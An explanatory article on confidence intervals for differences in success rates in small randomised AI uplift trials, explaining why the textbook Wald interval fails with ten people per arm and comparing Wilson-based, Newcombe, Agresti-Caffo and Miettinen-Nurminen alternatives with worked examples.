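# Interval estimation for differences in proportions in small trials of AI uplift

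## What an uplift trial measures and what an interval adds

An uplift trial tests whether access to an AI system changes how well people perform a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to an AI arm or a control arm. People in the AI arm may use the system, usually alongside the ordinary internet. People in the control arm get only the comparison resources, usually the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone attempts the same task, and a grader marks each attempt, ideally without knowing which arm it came from. In the simplest design, each attempt is marked as a success or a failure, and the result is a success rate for each arm.

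Random assignment lets researchers interpret a difference between the arms as an effect of the AI. If participants chose their own arm, the keener or more capable ones might gather in one. Randomly assigned arms can still be uneven, especially when they are small, but the imbalance is not systematically in favour of either arm, and researchers can calculate its likely size.

Uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system brings about, compared with a control condition. It is negative when people do worse with the system than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists several competing senses of the word. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, count any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute applied the word to bad actors carrying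 out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which is a different quantity because measuring it requires no participants or control arm.

Consider an invented trial with twenty participants, ten in each arm:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Control arm | 2 | 8 | 20% |

The difference in proportions, meaning the success rate in the AI arm minus the success rate in the control arm, is 50 percentage points. (One could also divide the rates and report that people succeeded 3.5 times as often with AI.) This is a point estimate, a single value computed from the data with no statement of its uncertainty. Whether 50 points is a large difference depends on how much the success counts in two arms of ten people each can vary by chance.

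### The binomial model

Write p₁ for the true success rate with AI: the probability that a person from the population the trial samples would succeed if given the system. Write p₂ for the true success rate with the control resources. Nobody ever sees p₁ or p₂. Researchers see the observed rates, x₁/n₁ and x₂/n₂, where x is the number of successes in an arm and n the number of people in it. If participants succeed or fail independently of one another, the number of successes X in an arm follows the binomial distribution:

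P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n participants succeed. The participants can differ in ability, because p averages over those differences as long as each person is a random draw from the same population and attempts the task once. The independence assumption is easier to violate. It fails if people in one arm share tips, or if an analyst counts ten answers from one person as answers from ten people.

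Suppose the invented trial's results matched the true success rates exactly, so that p₁ is 70% and p₂ is 20%, and we reran the trial many times with new participants. The AI arm would produce exactly seven successes in only 27% of the repeats, and between five and nine in about 92%. The control arm would produce two successes in 30% of repeats, none in 11%, and four or more in 12%. Seven and two would occur together in about 8% of repeats.

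The observed difference varies more across repeats of the trial than either rate does, because it combines the chance variation in both arms. With a true uplift of 50 points, it would be 30 points or less in 21% of repeats and 70 points or more in 22%.

The standard error compresses this spread into one number: the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated trials. For the difference between two independent arms it is

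SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With true rates of 70% and 20% and ten people per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(0.021 + 0.016) = 0.192, or about 19 percentage points. With 1,000 people per arm, it would be 1.9 points.

The reasoning so far starts from known true rates and works forward to the data. A reader of a trial has only the data and must infer the true rates, which means considering whether a much smaller uplift could have produced the same table. If the true rates were 55% and 35%, an uplift of 20 points, a trial with ten people per arm would still show a gap of 50 points or more about one time in eight. An observed gap of 50 points therefore does not, on its own, rule out a true uplift of 20.

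### Confidence intervals and p-values

A confidence interval gives a range in place of the single value. The range varies from trial to trial while the true value stays fixed, and the procedure for computing it is designed so that the range contains the true value in a stated share of repeated trials, usually 95%. Suppose 1,000 teams each run the invented trial with their own twenty participants and compute a 95% interval by the same method. If the method works as intended, about 950 of the intervals will contain the true difference and about 50 will miss it, but no team can tell from its own data whether its interval contains the true difference.

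A method's coverage is the share of repeated trials in which its interval contains the true difference, p₁ − p₂. With two arms of ten, only 11 × 11 = 121 results are possible, so one can calculate coverage exactly. For a given pair of true rates, it is the sum of the binomial probabilities of the results whose interval contains p₁ − p₂. The coverage of a nominal 95% interval changes with the true rates, and for some commonly used methods it can fall well below 95%.

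The 95% describes how often the procedure should produce an interval that contains the true difference. It is not the probability that a particular team's interval contains it, because once that interval is computed, the true difference is either inside or outside. Calculating such a probability requires a view, formed before seeing the data, of which values are plausible. Bayesian methods start with such a view, and the range they produce is called a credible interval.

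People who work with both credible intervals and confidence intervals still confuse them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 for the ratio of success rates on its core laboratory tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain account of the same trial by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran it, rounds the range to 0.69 to 2.4 and presents it immediately after a remark about wide confidence intervals.

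A 95% interval is also not a forecast of the next trial. If the same team ran a second trial of the same size, the new estimate would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time (by the usual normal approximation), because both estimates vary by chance. The interval also does not describe how much individual participants gained, because it is for the difference between two averages. A trial in which each person works in only one arm cannot show how that person would have done in the other.

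Significance tests address a narrower question. The null hypothesis is that the AI makes no difference (p₁ = p₂). The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In the invented trial, nine of twenty people succeeded overall, so suppose that both arms share a true rate of 45%. The arms would then differ by five or more successes, in either direction, in about 4% of trials. Nobody knows the shared rate, and different tests handle this in different ways. With these twenty people, the choice of test is enough to move the p-value across the customary 0.05 threshold.

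A p-value of 0.04 does not mean a 4% chance that the AI has no effect, and on its own it does not show how large the effect might be. Kelly and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the effect in its original units with a 95% interval, next to the exact p-value. They also want a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. The invented trial's p-value of 0.04 is well above that threshold, despite the 50-point gap.

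### How large real panels are

Ten people per arm is small, but real trials can be that small. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. They discussed 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials with at least two arms. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. A study of the median size, split evenly between two arms, would have 55 people in each, which lowers the standard error of the difference to about 8 percentage points if the true rates are 70% and 20%.

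These 16 studies probably underrepresent the trials that developers run for themselves, because the interviewers found people largely through referrals and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. The developer trials on record are small. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers, lists an Anthropic trial on planning the acquisition of a bioweapon with groups of 8 to 10 participants.

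In 2026 Anthropic reported another trial in the system card that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The control arm had six people, and the two arms with AI models had ten and twelve. Graders counted the critical failures in each protocol instead of marking it as a success or failure. No participant produced a complete protocol, so if success had required one, the success rate in every arm and the observed difference between arms would have been zero.

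Samples are this small partly because suitable participants are scarce. Experts come from small professions and charge accordingly. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Misuse researchers are most interested in malicious actors, but they can't recruit them, so they look for stand-ins. Some teams also prefer a smaller, carefully selected group, because similar participants give less varied results and are more likely to stay to the end.

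Time and bench space limit laboratory trials even when the participants are novices. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants and ran for eight weeks. Each person was paid to attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, in a fully equipped laboratory, and the organisers needed morning and afternoon shifts to fit everyone in. Earlier hands-on studies of this kind were mostly pilots with ten people or fewer.

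Desk-based tasks are cheaper, and some teams use the savings to collect more answers per person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes ten people without a science background who worked through several sets of questions over two months, and a separate group of 47 people with science and programming experience who typically completed one task each. The first design yields many more answers than people, so the number of answers is a poor guide to how much we can learn from the trial about people in general.

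### Errors that no interval measures

Sampling error is the part of the gap between estimate and truth that comes from chance in who took part, which arm they were assigned to, and how they performed on the day. A confidence interval measures only this error. Adding participants reduces it but does not correct flaws in the trial's design.

Suppose that in the invented trial the true rates are again 70% and 20%, but one control participant in five secretly uses an AI system at home and does as well as the people in the AI arm. The control arm's expected success rate rises to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%, and the expected difference falls from 50 points to 40. With ten people per arm, this 10-point bias would be hard to distinguish from random variation. With 10,000 per arm and the same rate of cheating, the 95% interval would be less than 3 points wide, would lie close to 40, and would almost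 certainly exclude the true value of 50.

Contamination of this sort is a concern because control participants can get a chatbot far more easily than patients in a drug trial can get the drug. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but 4 of their 76 control participants still reported occasional use. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. The effects of expectations are harder to block, because participants know whether they have the AI and may try harder or give up sooner as a result.

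Kelly and colleagues sort such problems into four types of validity, borrowed from the social sciences. Statistical conclusion validity covers intervals, p-values and sample size. Internal validity is about whether the AI caused the difference, construct validity about whether the task measures the ability of interest, and external validity about whether the result carries over to other people, settings and systems. A trial can do well on statistical conclusion validity and badly on the other three.

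Unrealistic tasks are the standard example of a construct problem. Real misuse has many possible routes, and a study has to pick one or two and simplify them to be feasible. The laboratory trial, for instance, left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants did the steps as separate tasks. Practitioners warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on untested routes.

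An uplift estimate applies to the models that participants used, and these can change during a trial. In the laboratory trial, two new models became available to the AI arm partway through. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined that trial's transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had frequently given participants incorrect advice. They contrast a model from that period, which recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, with a 2026 model that got both right. Better advice may not lead to more successes at the bench, and finding out whether it does would take a new trial with new participants, because no statistical adjustment of the 2025 data can settle the question.

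## The textbook interval and why it fails in small panels

The Wald interval is the 95% confidence interval that nearly every introductory statistics textbook gives for a difference between two success rates. It is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. It works well in large trials, but with ten people per arm it can miss the true difference more than 10% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

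### From the central limit theorem to an interval

If each participant is scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, an arm's success rate is the average of its scores. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this average approaches a normal distribution as n grows, even though each score is either 0 or 1. The difference between two independent, normally distributed averages is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

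A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. In a large trial, the observed difference therefore has a 95% probability of lying within 1.96 standard errors of the true difference. Whenever it does, the true difference also lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one.

Because p₁ and p₂ are unknown, the Wald interval substitutes the observed rates, written p̂₁ and p̂₂, in the standard error:

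(p̂₁ − p̂₂) ± 1.96 · √( p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂ )

In the invented trial (7 of 10 against 2 of 10), the estimated standard error is 0.192, and the interval is 0.50 ± 0.377, or about 12 to 88 percentage points.

The method therefore assumes that the observed difference is approximately normally distributed and that the observed rates are close enough to the true ones to give the right standard error. Textbooks usually require a minimum count, such as at least five (or ten) successes and at least that many failures in each arm. The invented trial does not meet this condition because the AI arm has only three failures and the control arm only two successes.

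### The pooled z-test

The Wald interval is usually paired with the two-proportion z-test, which divides the observed difference by a standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The test uses the pooled success rate of 45% as the shared rate under the null hypothesis.

z = 0.50 / √( 0.45 × 0.55 × (1/10 + 1/10) ) = 0.50 / 0.222 = 2.25

The two-sided p-value is about 0.025.

The interval can't use the pooled standard error, which assumes that both arms have the same true rate, because the interval has to work for any true difference. When each arm has n participants, the squared pooled standard error exceeds the squared unpooled one by d²/(2n), where d is the observed difference. The test uses the pooled standard error, so it is stricter than the interval. With the interval's standard error of 0.192, the test would give a z of 2.60 and a p-value of 0.009.

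As a result, the test and the interval can disagree. Suppose 6 of 10 people succeeded with AI and 2 of 10 succeeded without it. The Wald interval for the difference would run from 0.8 to 79 percentage points, which excludes zero, but the z-test would give a p-value of 0.07. Whether a team claimed an effect could then depend on which of the two it reported.

The p-value of 0.025 is also too low, since the exact binomial probability at a shared rate of 45% is 4%, as given earlier. The p-value is too low because the normal curve is continuous while the gap in successes is always a whole number, so the area beyond 5 leaves out roughly half the probability of a gap of exactly 5.

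### What goes wrong with extreme results

If both arms score 0 of 10, both estimated variances are zero and the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, list the other cases: when everyone in both arms succeeds, the interval is again 0 to 0, and when everyone succeeds in one arm and nobody does in the other, it is a single point at plus or minus 100 percentage points. If the true success rates were 20% with AI and 5% without, about 6% of trials with ten people per arm would have no successes in either arm, and the 0 to 0 interval, taken at face value, would wrongly rule out any effect of the AI. The Claude Mythos Preview trial would have given this interval for every pair of arms if success had required a complete protocol.

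The textbook interval also fails when only one arm has no successes. If 3 of 10 participants succeed in the treatment arm and 0 of 10 in the control arm, the control arm adds nothing to the standard error, as though ten failures had established that its true success rate is exactly zero. The resulting interval runs from 1.6 to 58 percentage points, which excludes zero.

The Wald interval can also include impossible values. A difference in proportions can't exceed 100 percentage points, but 9 of 10 against 1 of 10 gives an interval of 54 to 106 points. Truncating the interval at 100 removes the impossible values, but Fagerland and colleagues warn that the result may still be unsatisfactory. Intervals for single rates have the same problem. For the control arm of the invented trial, the Wald interval is about −5% to 45%.

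These problems arise because the estimated standard error is unreliable and tends to be too small when a true rate is near 0 or 1. On average, p̂(1 − p̂) is only (n − 1)/n times p(1 − p), so with ten people the estimated variance is on average 10% too low. Individual estimates can be much further off. With a true rate of 5%, about 60% of ten-person arms have no successes, which makes the estimated standard error zero when the real one is 6.9 points.

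Suppose an AI system raises the success rate on a hard task from 2% to 10%. With ten people per arm, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true 8-point uplift in only about 70% of trials. Nearly all the misses would come from the 28% of trials in which nobody in either arm succeeded.

### Coverage at ordinary success rates

The Wald interval does better at less extreme rates, but its coverage is still below the nominal level. With the true rates assumed earlier for the invented trial, 70% and 20%, its coverage is 89%.

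The whole Wald interval lies above the true uplift in about 9% of trials and below it in fewer than 2%, so a team in this position that relied on it would be much more likely to overstate the AI's effect than to understate it. Observed gaps of 80 points or more occur only when the observed rates are close to 100% and 0%, where standard errors are small, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest above the true uplift.

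Simply widening the Wald interval is a poor remedy. Agresti and Caffo (2000) point out in *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions* that it already tends to be too long for moderate rates. They attribute its poor performance partly to centring it exactly on the observed difference. Better approximate intervals shift the centre away from the observed difference.

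Coverage also jumps with small changes in the true rates. If the control rate stays at 20%, coverage is 87% when the AI arm's true rate is 73% and 89% when it is 74%. This happens because the counts are whole numbers, so with 10 participants per arm there are only 121 possible results, each with a fixed interval. For example, the interval for 9 of 10 against 1 of 10 has a lower limit of 53.7 points, so it misses a true uplift of 53 points but contains one of 54. That result occurs in 4% to 5% of trials, and all of them change from misses to hits when the true uplift passes 53.7 points. A few less likely results change from hits to misses, which partly offsets the gain in coverage.

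Since no single pair of rates is representative, Agresti and Caffo averaged coverage over all pairs of true rates, giving each pair equal weight. The last column of the table shows how often coverage was below 93%.

| People per arm | Average coverage of 95% Wald interval | Share of rate pairs with coverage below 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 89.1% | 88% |
| 20 and 20 | 92.4% | 40% |
| 30 and 30 | 93.3% | 18% |
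| 30 and 10 | 89.5% | 93% |

Adding twenty people to only one arm barely helps, because the smaller arm dominates the standard error.

Fagerland and colleagues found better coverage with ten people per arm, at 92% to 94% in most situations. Their figure is for a true difference of 20 points, whereas the average of 89% includes very large differences and rates close to 0 and 1. Even so, they found that the interval was too narrow for most true rates at 40 people per arm, and that its coverage was generally close to 95% only at about 100 per arm. The median study that Paskov and colleagues heard about falls between those two sizes, with 55 people per arm if split evenly.

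### The same failure in small AI evaluations

The same problem arises when researchers test AI models directly, with questions in place of participants. In their ICML position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. On a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, they found that some of these intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

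Their main evidence comes from simulation, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total, and they repeated this with five random seeds. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate, at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%.

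For a single success rate, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of true rates. When true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so 2 datasets in 101 are all failures or all successes and give an interval of zero width. Those datasets account for about 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses. An evaluation with a moderate success rate would rarely produce such a dataset with 100 questions.

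The most relevant comparison for uplift trials is between two models that answer independently, for example on different sets of questions, because it has the same structure as two arms of different people. Bowyer and colleagues plot the coverage of the standard (Wald) interval for this difference and describe it as far below the target at small sample sizes. They drew both true rates uniformly, as Agresti and Caffo did in their averages, so the expected coverage is the same, at 89.1% with 10 observations per group and 93.3% with 30. With 3 per group, 4 of the 16 equally likely results give an interval of zero width, so average coverage can be no higher than 75%.

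The simulation adds little to what statisticians had worked out about this interval 25 years earlier, but it shows that the known defects apply to current AI evaluations, and it tests several other methods on the same data. Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage at all four sizes.

### Corrections that do not solve the problem

An old repair, the continuity correction, adds (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/2 to each side of the interval to account for counts being whole numbers. In the invented trial this adds 10 points to each side, giving an interval of 2 to 98 points. The correction also prevents zero width, so 0 of 10 against 0 of 10 now gives −10 to 10 points. But the limits exceed the possible range more often, and Fagerland and colleagues judge the corrected interval generally too conservative even in large samples.

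Another fix is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which statisticians use for averages of small samples. Bowyer and colleagues found that this improved coverage but made the intervals very wide. They dismiss the method because its intervals can be more than 1 wide, which is a little harsh, since a difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The more basic objection is that when the standard error is zero, the interval still has zero width, however large the multiplier.

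The bootstrap looks more promising because it does not assume a normal distribution. The analyst draws a new sample of ten from each arm's results, with replacement, so some people may appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then computes the difference between the arms, repeats this thousands of times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Resampling success-or-failure data is an indirect way of simulating a trial whose true rates are exactly the observed ones. It amounts to drawing binomial counts with a success probability of 70% for the AI arm and 20% for the control arm. In the invented trial, the resulting interval is 10 to 80 points, somewhat narrower than the Wald interval. The resampled differences have a standard deviation of 0.192, the same as the Wald standard error, because both calculations treat the observed rates as the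 true ones.

More bootstrap resamples make the simulation more precise but add no information about people outside the trial. If an arm had no successes, every resample of it has none, so the interval for 0 of 10 against 0 of 10 again has zero width. Bootstrap limits do at least stay within the possible range. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per interval and still found coverage well below the nominal level in small datasets.

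### Where the two sides agree

The best-known statement of the advice that Bowyer and colleagues oppose is Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to change how developers reported results, because they printed the highest score in bold and often gave no measure of uncertainty. He recommends calculating standard errors from the central limit theorem and using intervals of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For two models with separately reported scores, his formula combines the two standard errors as the Wald interval does. He regards the bootstrap as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The Python library *evalci* (2026) builds on Miller's work and packages this kind of analysis. In an accompanying reanalysis of a public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant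 after correction for multiple comparisons.

Miller limits his advice to evaluations with a large number of questions. Two of the three evaluations in his main example have thousands, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new ones, because about that many are needed to detect a difference of 3 points reliably. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal-approximation intervals at that scale, but disagree with him about evaluations with tens or hundreds of questions, such as the third in his example, which has 164. They argue that better methods are about as easy to use and lose nothing when the sample is large enough. They don't name an exact cut-off because it would depend on the circumstances.

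The success rate is the most important of those circumstances. Agresti and Caffo cite calculations by Brown and colleagues on how large a single group must be for the coverage of its 95% Wald interval to stay at 94% or more. The group needs 646 people if the true rate is 10% and 7,963 if it is 1%, which is more than the total enrolment of the largest study that Paskov and colleagues heard about. Neither side's argument supports a Wald interval for twenty participants, and when success is rare even several hundred may not be enough.

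## Approximate intervals that work better

The Wald interval uses one standard error, computed from the observed rates, to set both of its limits. But the standard error depends on the true rates, so a fair test of whether a possible true rate fits the data should use the standard error implied by that rate. Edwin Wilson used this idea to construct an interval for a single success rate in 1927, and the better intervals for a difference extend or imitate his method.

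These intervals are still approximate. Peer and Azriel (2023), in *Optimal confidence interval for the difference between proportions*, call an interval approximate if it is guaranteed to reach its stated coverage only as samples grow, and may fall short for some true rates. With ten people per arm, though, the coverage of these intervals is usually much closer to 95% than that of the Wald interval.

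### Wilson's interval for one success rate

In the AI arm of the invented trial, 7 of 10 people succeeded. If the true rate were 40%, the standard error would be √(0.4 × 0.6/10), or 15.5 percentage points, and the observed 70% would be 1.94 standard errors away. That is less than 1.96, so a test at the 5% level does not reject 40%. It does reject 39%, where the distance is 2.01 standard errors. Above 70%, the test does not reject 89% but does reject 90%.

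Wilson's interval contains every value of the proportion that a hypothesis test does not reject. Building an interval this way is called inverting a test, and the result is called a score interval when the test computes its standard error assuming that the tested value is true.

Nobody has to try the values one at a time. A value p survives if

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √( p(1 − p)/n )

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96. Squaring both sides and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic inequality:

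(1 + z²/n) · p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) · p + p̂² ≤ 0

The surviving values lie between its two roots, which are

p = [ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 of 10, the inequality is 1.384p² − 1.784p + 0.49 ≤ 0, and the Wilson interval runs from 0.397 to 0.892. For the control arm's 2 of 10, it runs from 0.057 to 0.510. Unlike the Wald interval, the Wilson interval cannot extend below 0 or above 1.

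Wilson's interval is not symmetric about the observed rate. For the AI arm, it extends 30 points below 70% but only 19 points above, because the standard error is 15.5 points at a true rate of 40% and 9.8 points at a true rate of 89%. Its centre is 64%, the success rate the arm would have if it included about four more people (z² = 3.84), half of whom succeeded. The same adjustment moves the centre of the control arm's interval from 20% to 28%.

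The interval also has a positive width when nobody succeeds. For 0 successes among n people, it runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), so if all ten people fail, the interval includes true success rates of up to 28%. With 55 people, half the number in the median study described earlier, the upper limit would be 6.5%.

Wu, Xu and Kim (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution*, simulated 10,000 samples for each of several sample sizes and true rates. With ten people and a true rate of 5%, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate in 40% of samples and Wilson's interval did in 91%. At a true rate of 20%, coverage was 88% for Wald and 97% for Wilson. Wilson's interval can also fall short of 95% coverage, but by a few percentage points.

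### Newcombe's hybrid interval

Subtracting the limits of the two Wilson intervals gives an interval for the difference that is too wide, because it assumes that chance errors were extreme in both arms at once and in opposite directions. The lower limit is 39.7% minus 51.0%, or −11 points, and the upper limit is 89.2% minus 5.7%, or 84 points.

Robert Newcombe's solution, published in 1998, copies the way in which standard errors combine. In the Wald interval for a difference, the distance from the estimate to either limit is the square root of the sum of two squares, one for each arm, and each square is that of the distance from the arm's observed rate to its own Wald limit. Newcombe kept this square-and-add rule but put in the distances to the Wilson limits. With l₁ and u₁ as the Wilson limits for the AI arm and l₂ and u₂ as those for the control arm, the interval is

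lower limit = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √( (p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)² )

upper limit = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √( (u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)² )

The lower limit uses l₁ and u₂ because the true difference is small when the AI arm's true rate is lower than observed and the control arm's is higher. For the invented trial:

lower limit = 0.50 − √(0.303² + 0.310²) = 0.50 − 0.434 = 0.066

upper limit = 0.50 + √(0.192² + 0.143²) = 0.50 + 0.240 = 0.740

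Newcombe's interval therefore runs from 7 to 74 percentage points, compared with 12 to 88 for the Wald interval. Both limits are lower, especially the upper one.

If nobody succeeds in either arm of a trial with 10 people per arm, Newcombe's interval runs from −28 to 28 points. Neither true rate can be below zero, so each limit depends on only one arm. The upper limit corresponds to a true rate of 28% with AI and zero without it, and the lower limit to the reverse. For complete protocols in the Claude Mythos Preview trial (0 of 10 people in the smaller AI arm, 0 of 6 in the control arm), the interval is −39 to 28 points. Zero successes among so few people are compatible with substantial uplift and with substantial harm to performance.

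### Adding a success and a failure to each arm

Agresti and Caffo wanted a method that students could use without solving quadratic equations. Agresti had already found, with Brent Coull, that one can imitate Wilson's interval for a single rate by adding two successes and two failures to the data and then computing the Wald interval. For two arms, Agresti and Caffo add one success and one failure to each:

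p̄₁ = (x₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 2), p̄₂ = (x₂ + 1)/(n₂ + 2)

(p̄₁ − p̄₂) ± 1.96 · √( p̄₁(1 − p̄₁)/(n₁ + 2) + p̄₂(1 − p̄₂)/(n₂ + 2) )

The invented trial becomes 8 of 12 against 3 of 12. The adjusted difference is 41.7 points with a standard error of 18.5, and the interval runs from 5 to 78 points. The invented participants are used only to compute the interval. As Fagerland and colleagues point out, the estimate of uplift is still the observed difference of 50 points.

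The choice of four extra observations is empirical. Agresti and Caffo drew 10,000 random combinations of arm sizes (between 10 and 30) and true rates, and calculated the coverage of the 95% interval after adding up to eight observations in total. Coverage fell below 93% in 57% of the combinations when they added none, 2.6% when they added two, 0.2% with four, 4.6% with six and 17% with eight. They knew of no simple derivation for the two-arm version, though they noted that it resembles a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible.

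Fagerland and colleagues mention that some statisticians object on principle to altering observed counts. The objection matters less for an interval than for an estimate, because an interval is judged by how often it contains the true difference, which can be calculated. Agresti and Caffo joke that their method works even without data. With no participants, it gives an interval from −100 to 100 points, which appropriately rules out no possible difference.

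A more practical drawback is that the interval can still extend past the possible range. If all ten people succeed with AI and none of the ten succeed without it, the interval is 61 to 105 points and has to be cut off at 100. Newcombe's interval for the same result is 61 to 100, and it never extends past the possible range.

### Inverting a test of the difference

A more direct extension of Wilson's method tests every possible value of the difference and keeps those the test does not reject. This is harder than for a single proportion because the difference alone does not determine the standard error. A true uplift of 5 points could mean 47% against 42%, or 10% against 5%, and the observed difference would vary much more from trial to trial in the first case.

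Mee (1984) and Miettinen and Nurminen (1985) dealt with this by re-estimating both rates for each hypothesised difference. Among all pairs of rates that differ by exactly Δ, their methods choose the pair under which the observed results would have been most probable. If p̃₁ and p̃₂ are those rates, the test statistic is

T(Δ) = (p̂₁ − p̂₂ − Δ) / √( p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/n₁ + p̃₂(1 − p̃₂)/n₂ )

and Mee's interval contains every Δ for which T lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Miettinen and Nurminen multiply the variance by N/(N − 1), where N is the total number of participants. This makes the interval slightly wider in small trials and has almost no effect in large ones. One can find p̃₁ and p̃₂ by solving a cubic equation, but the limits themselves require a numerical search.

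In the invented trial, the Miettinen–Nurminen interval runs from 5.3 to 78.0 points. At the lower limit, the rates that best fit the data are 47.4% and 42.1%. They give a standard error of 22.8 points, which puts the observed difference of 50 points 1.96 standard errors above the limit. At the upper limit, the rates are 86.6% and 8.6%, and the standard error is only 14.3 points. Mee's version, which omits the correction, runs from 6.5 to 77.6 points.

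Unlike the Wald interval, Mee's interval always agrees with the pooled z-test on whether a difference is significant. If the hypothesised difference is zero, the most probable shared rate is the pooled success rate, so T is the pooled z-test statistic. Mee's interval therefore excludes zero exactly when that test gives a p-value below 0.05. It also agrees with Pearson's chi-squared test, whose statistic is the square of the z-test's. For 6 of 10 against 2 of 10, where the Wald interval and the z-test disagreed, Mee's interval includes zero, in line with the test.

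### Five results compared

The following table gives the 95% intervals, in percentage points, for five possible results with ten people per arm.

| AI arm, control arm | Wald | Newcombe | Agresti–Caffo | Miettinen–Nurminen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10, 2 of 10 | 12 to 88 | 7 to 74 | 5 to 78 | 5 to 78 |
| 6 of 10, 2 of 10 | 1 to 79 | −2 to 67 | −4 to 70 | −4 to 71 |
| 3 of 10, 0 of 10 | 2 to 58 | −4 to 60 | −6 to 56 | −3 to 61 |
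| 9 of 10, 1 of 10 | 54 to 106 | 37 to 92 | 37 to 96 | 39 to 95 |
| 0 of 10, 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | −28 to 28 | −22 to 22 | −29 to 29 |

The three better methods agree on which results have intervals that exclude zero, and their limits differ by a few points, mostly at the upper end. In the second and third rows, all three intervals include zero, but the Wald interval does not. For 9 of 10 against 1 of 10, their lower limits are about 15 points below the Wald limit, which matters for a claim that the AI raises success by at least 50 points.

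The differences between these intervals shrink quickly as trials grow. If 39 of 55 people succeeded with AI and 11 of 55 without, the Wald interval would run from 35 to 67 percentage points, Newcombe's from 33 to 64, and Agresti and Caffo's from 33 to 65.

Fagerland and colleagues work through a real example with rarer successes, a trial of adrenaline doses for children in cardiac arrest. After 24 hours, 7 of 34 children were alive in the standard-dose group and 1 of 34 in the high-dose group. All four intervals for the difference narrowly exclude zero. The lower limit was 1.2 percentage points by Agresti and Caffo's method, 1.9 by Newcombe's, 2.8 by Miettinen and Nurminen's and 2.9 by the Wald method, while the upper limits were all between 32 and 34.

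### How often the intervals contain the true difference

With true rates of 70% and 20% and ten people per arm, the Wald interval's coverage was 89%. Adding up the same binomial probabilities gives coverage of 95.7% for the Newcombe and Agresti–Caffo intervals, and 93.7% for the Mee and Miettinen–Nurminen intervals.

The intervals also miss in different directions. The Wald interval lies entirely above the true uplift in about 9% of trials. Newcombe's interval and Agresti and Caffo's lie entirely above it in only 0.3% of trials and entirely below it in 4%, so a team using either would seldom overstate the AI's effect and would more often understate it. The score intervals are better balanced, lying entirely above the true uplift in 2.4% of trials and entirely below it in 4%.

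Statisticians have compared the methods over many pairs of rates, since a single pair proves little. The best-known comparison is in the 1998 paper in which Newcombe introduced his interval. According to Peer and Azriel, he reviewed eleven methods and judged them by their average coverage, their minimum coverage and how often they missed. NCSS's *Two Proportions*, a chapter in a statistics package's manual, reports that he recommended the modified Wilson score method. Because he was judging his own proposal, it helps that other researchers later compared it with other methods.

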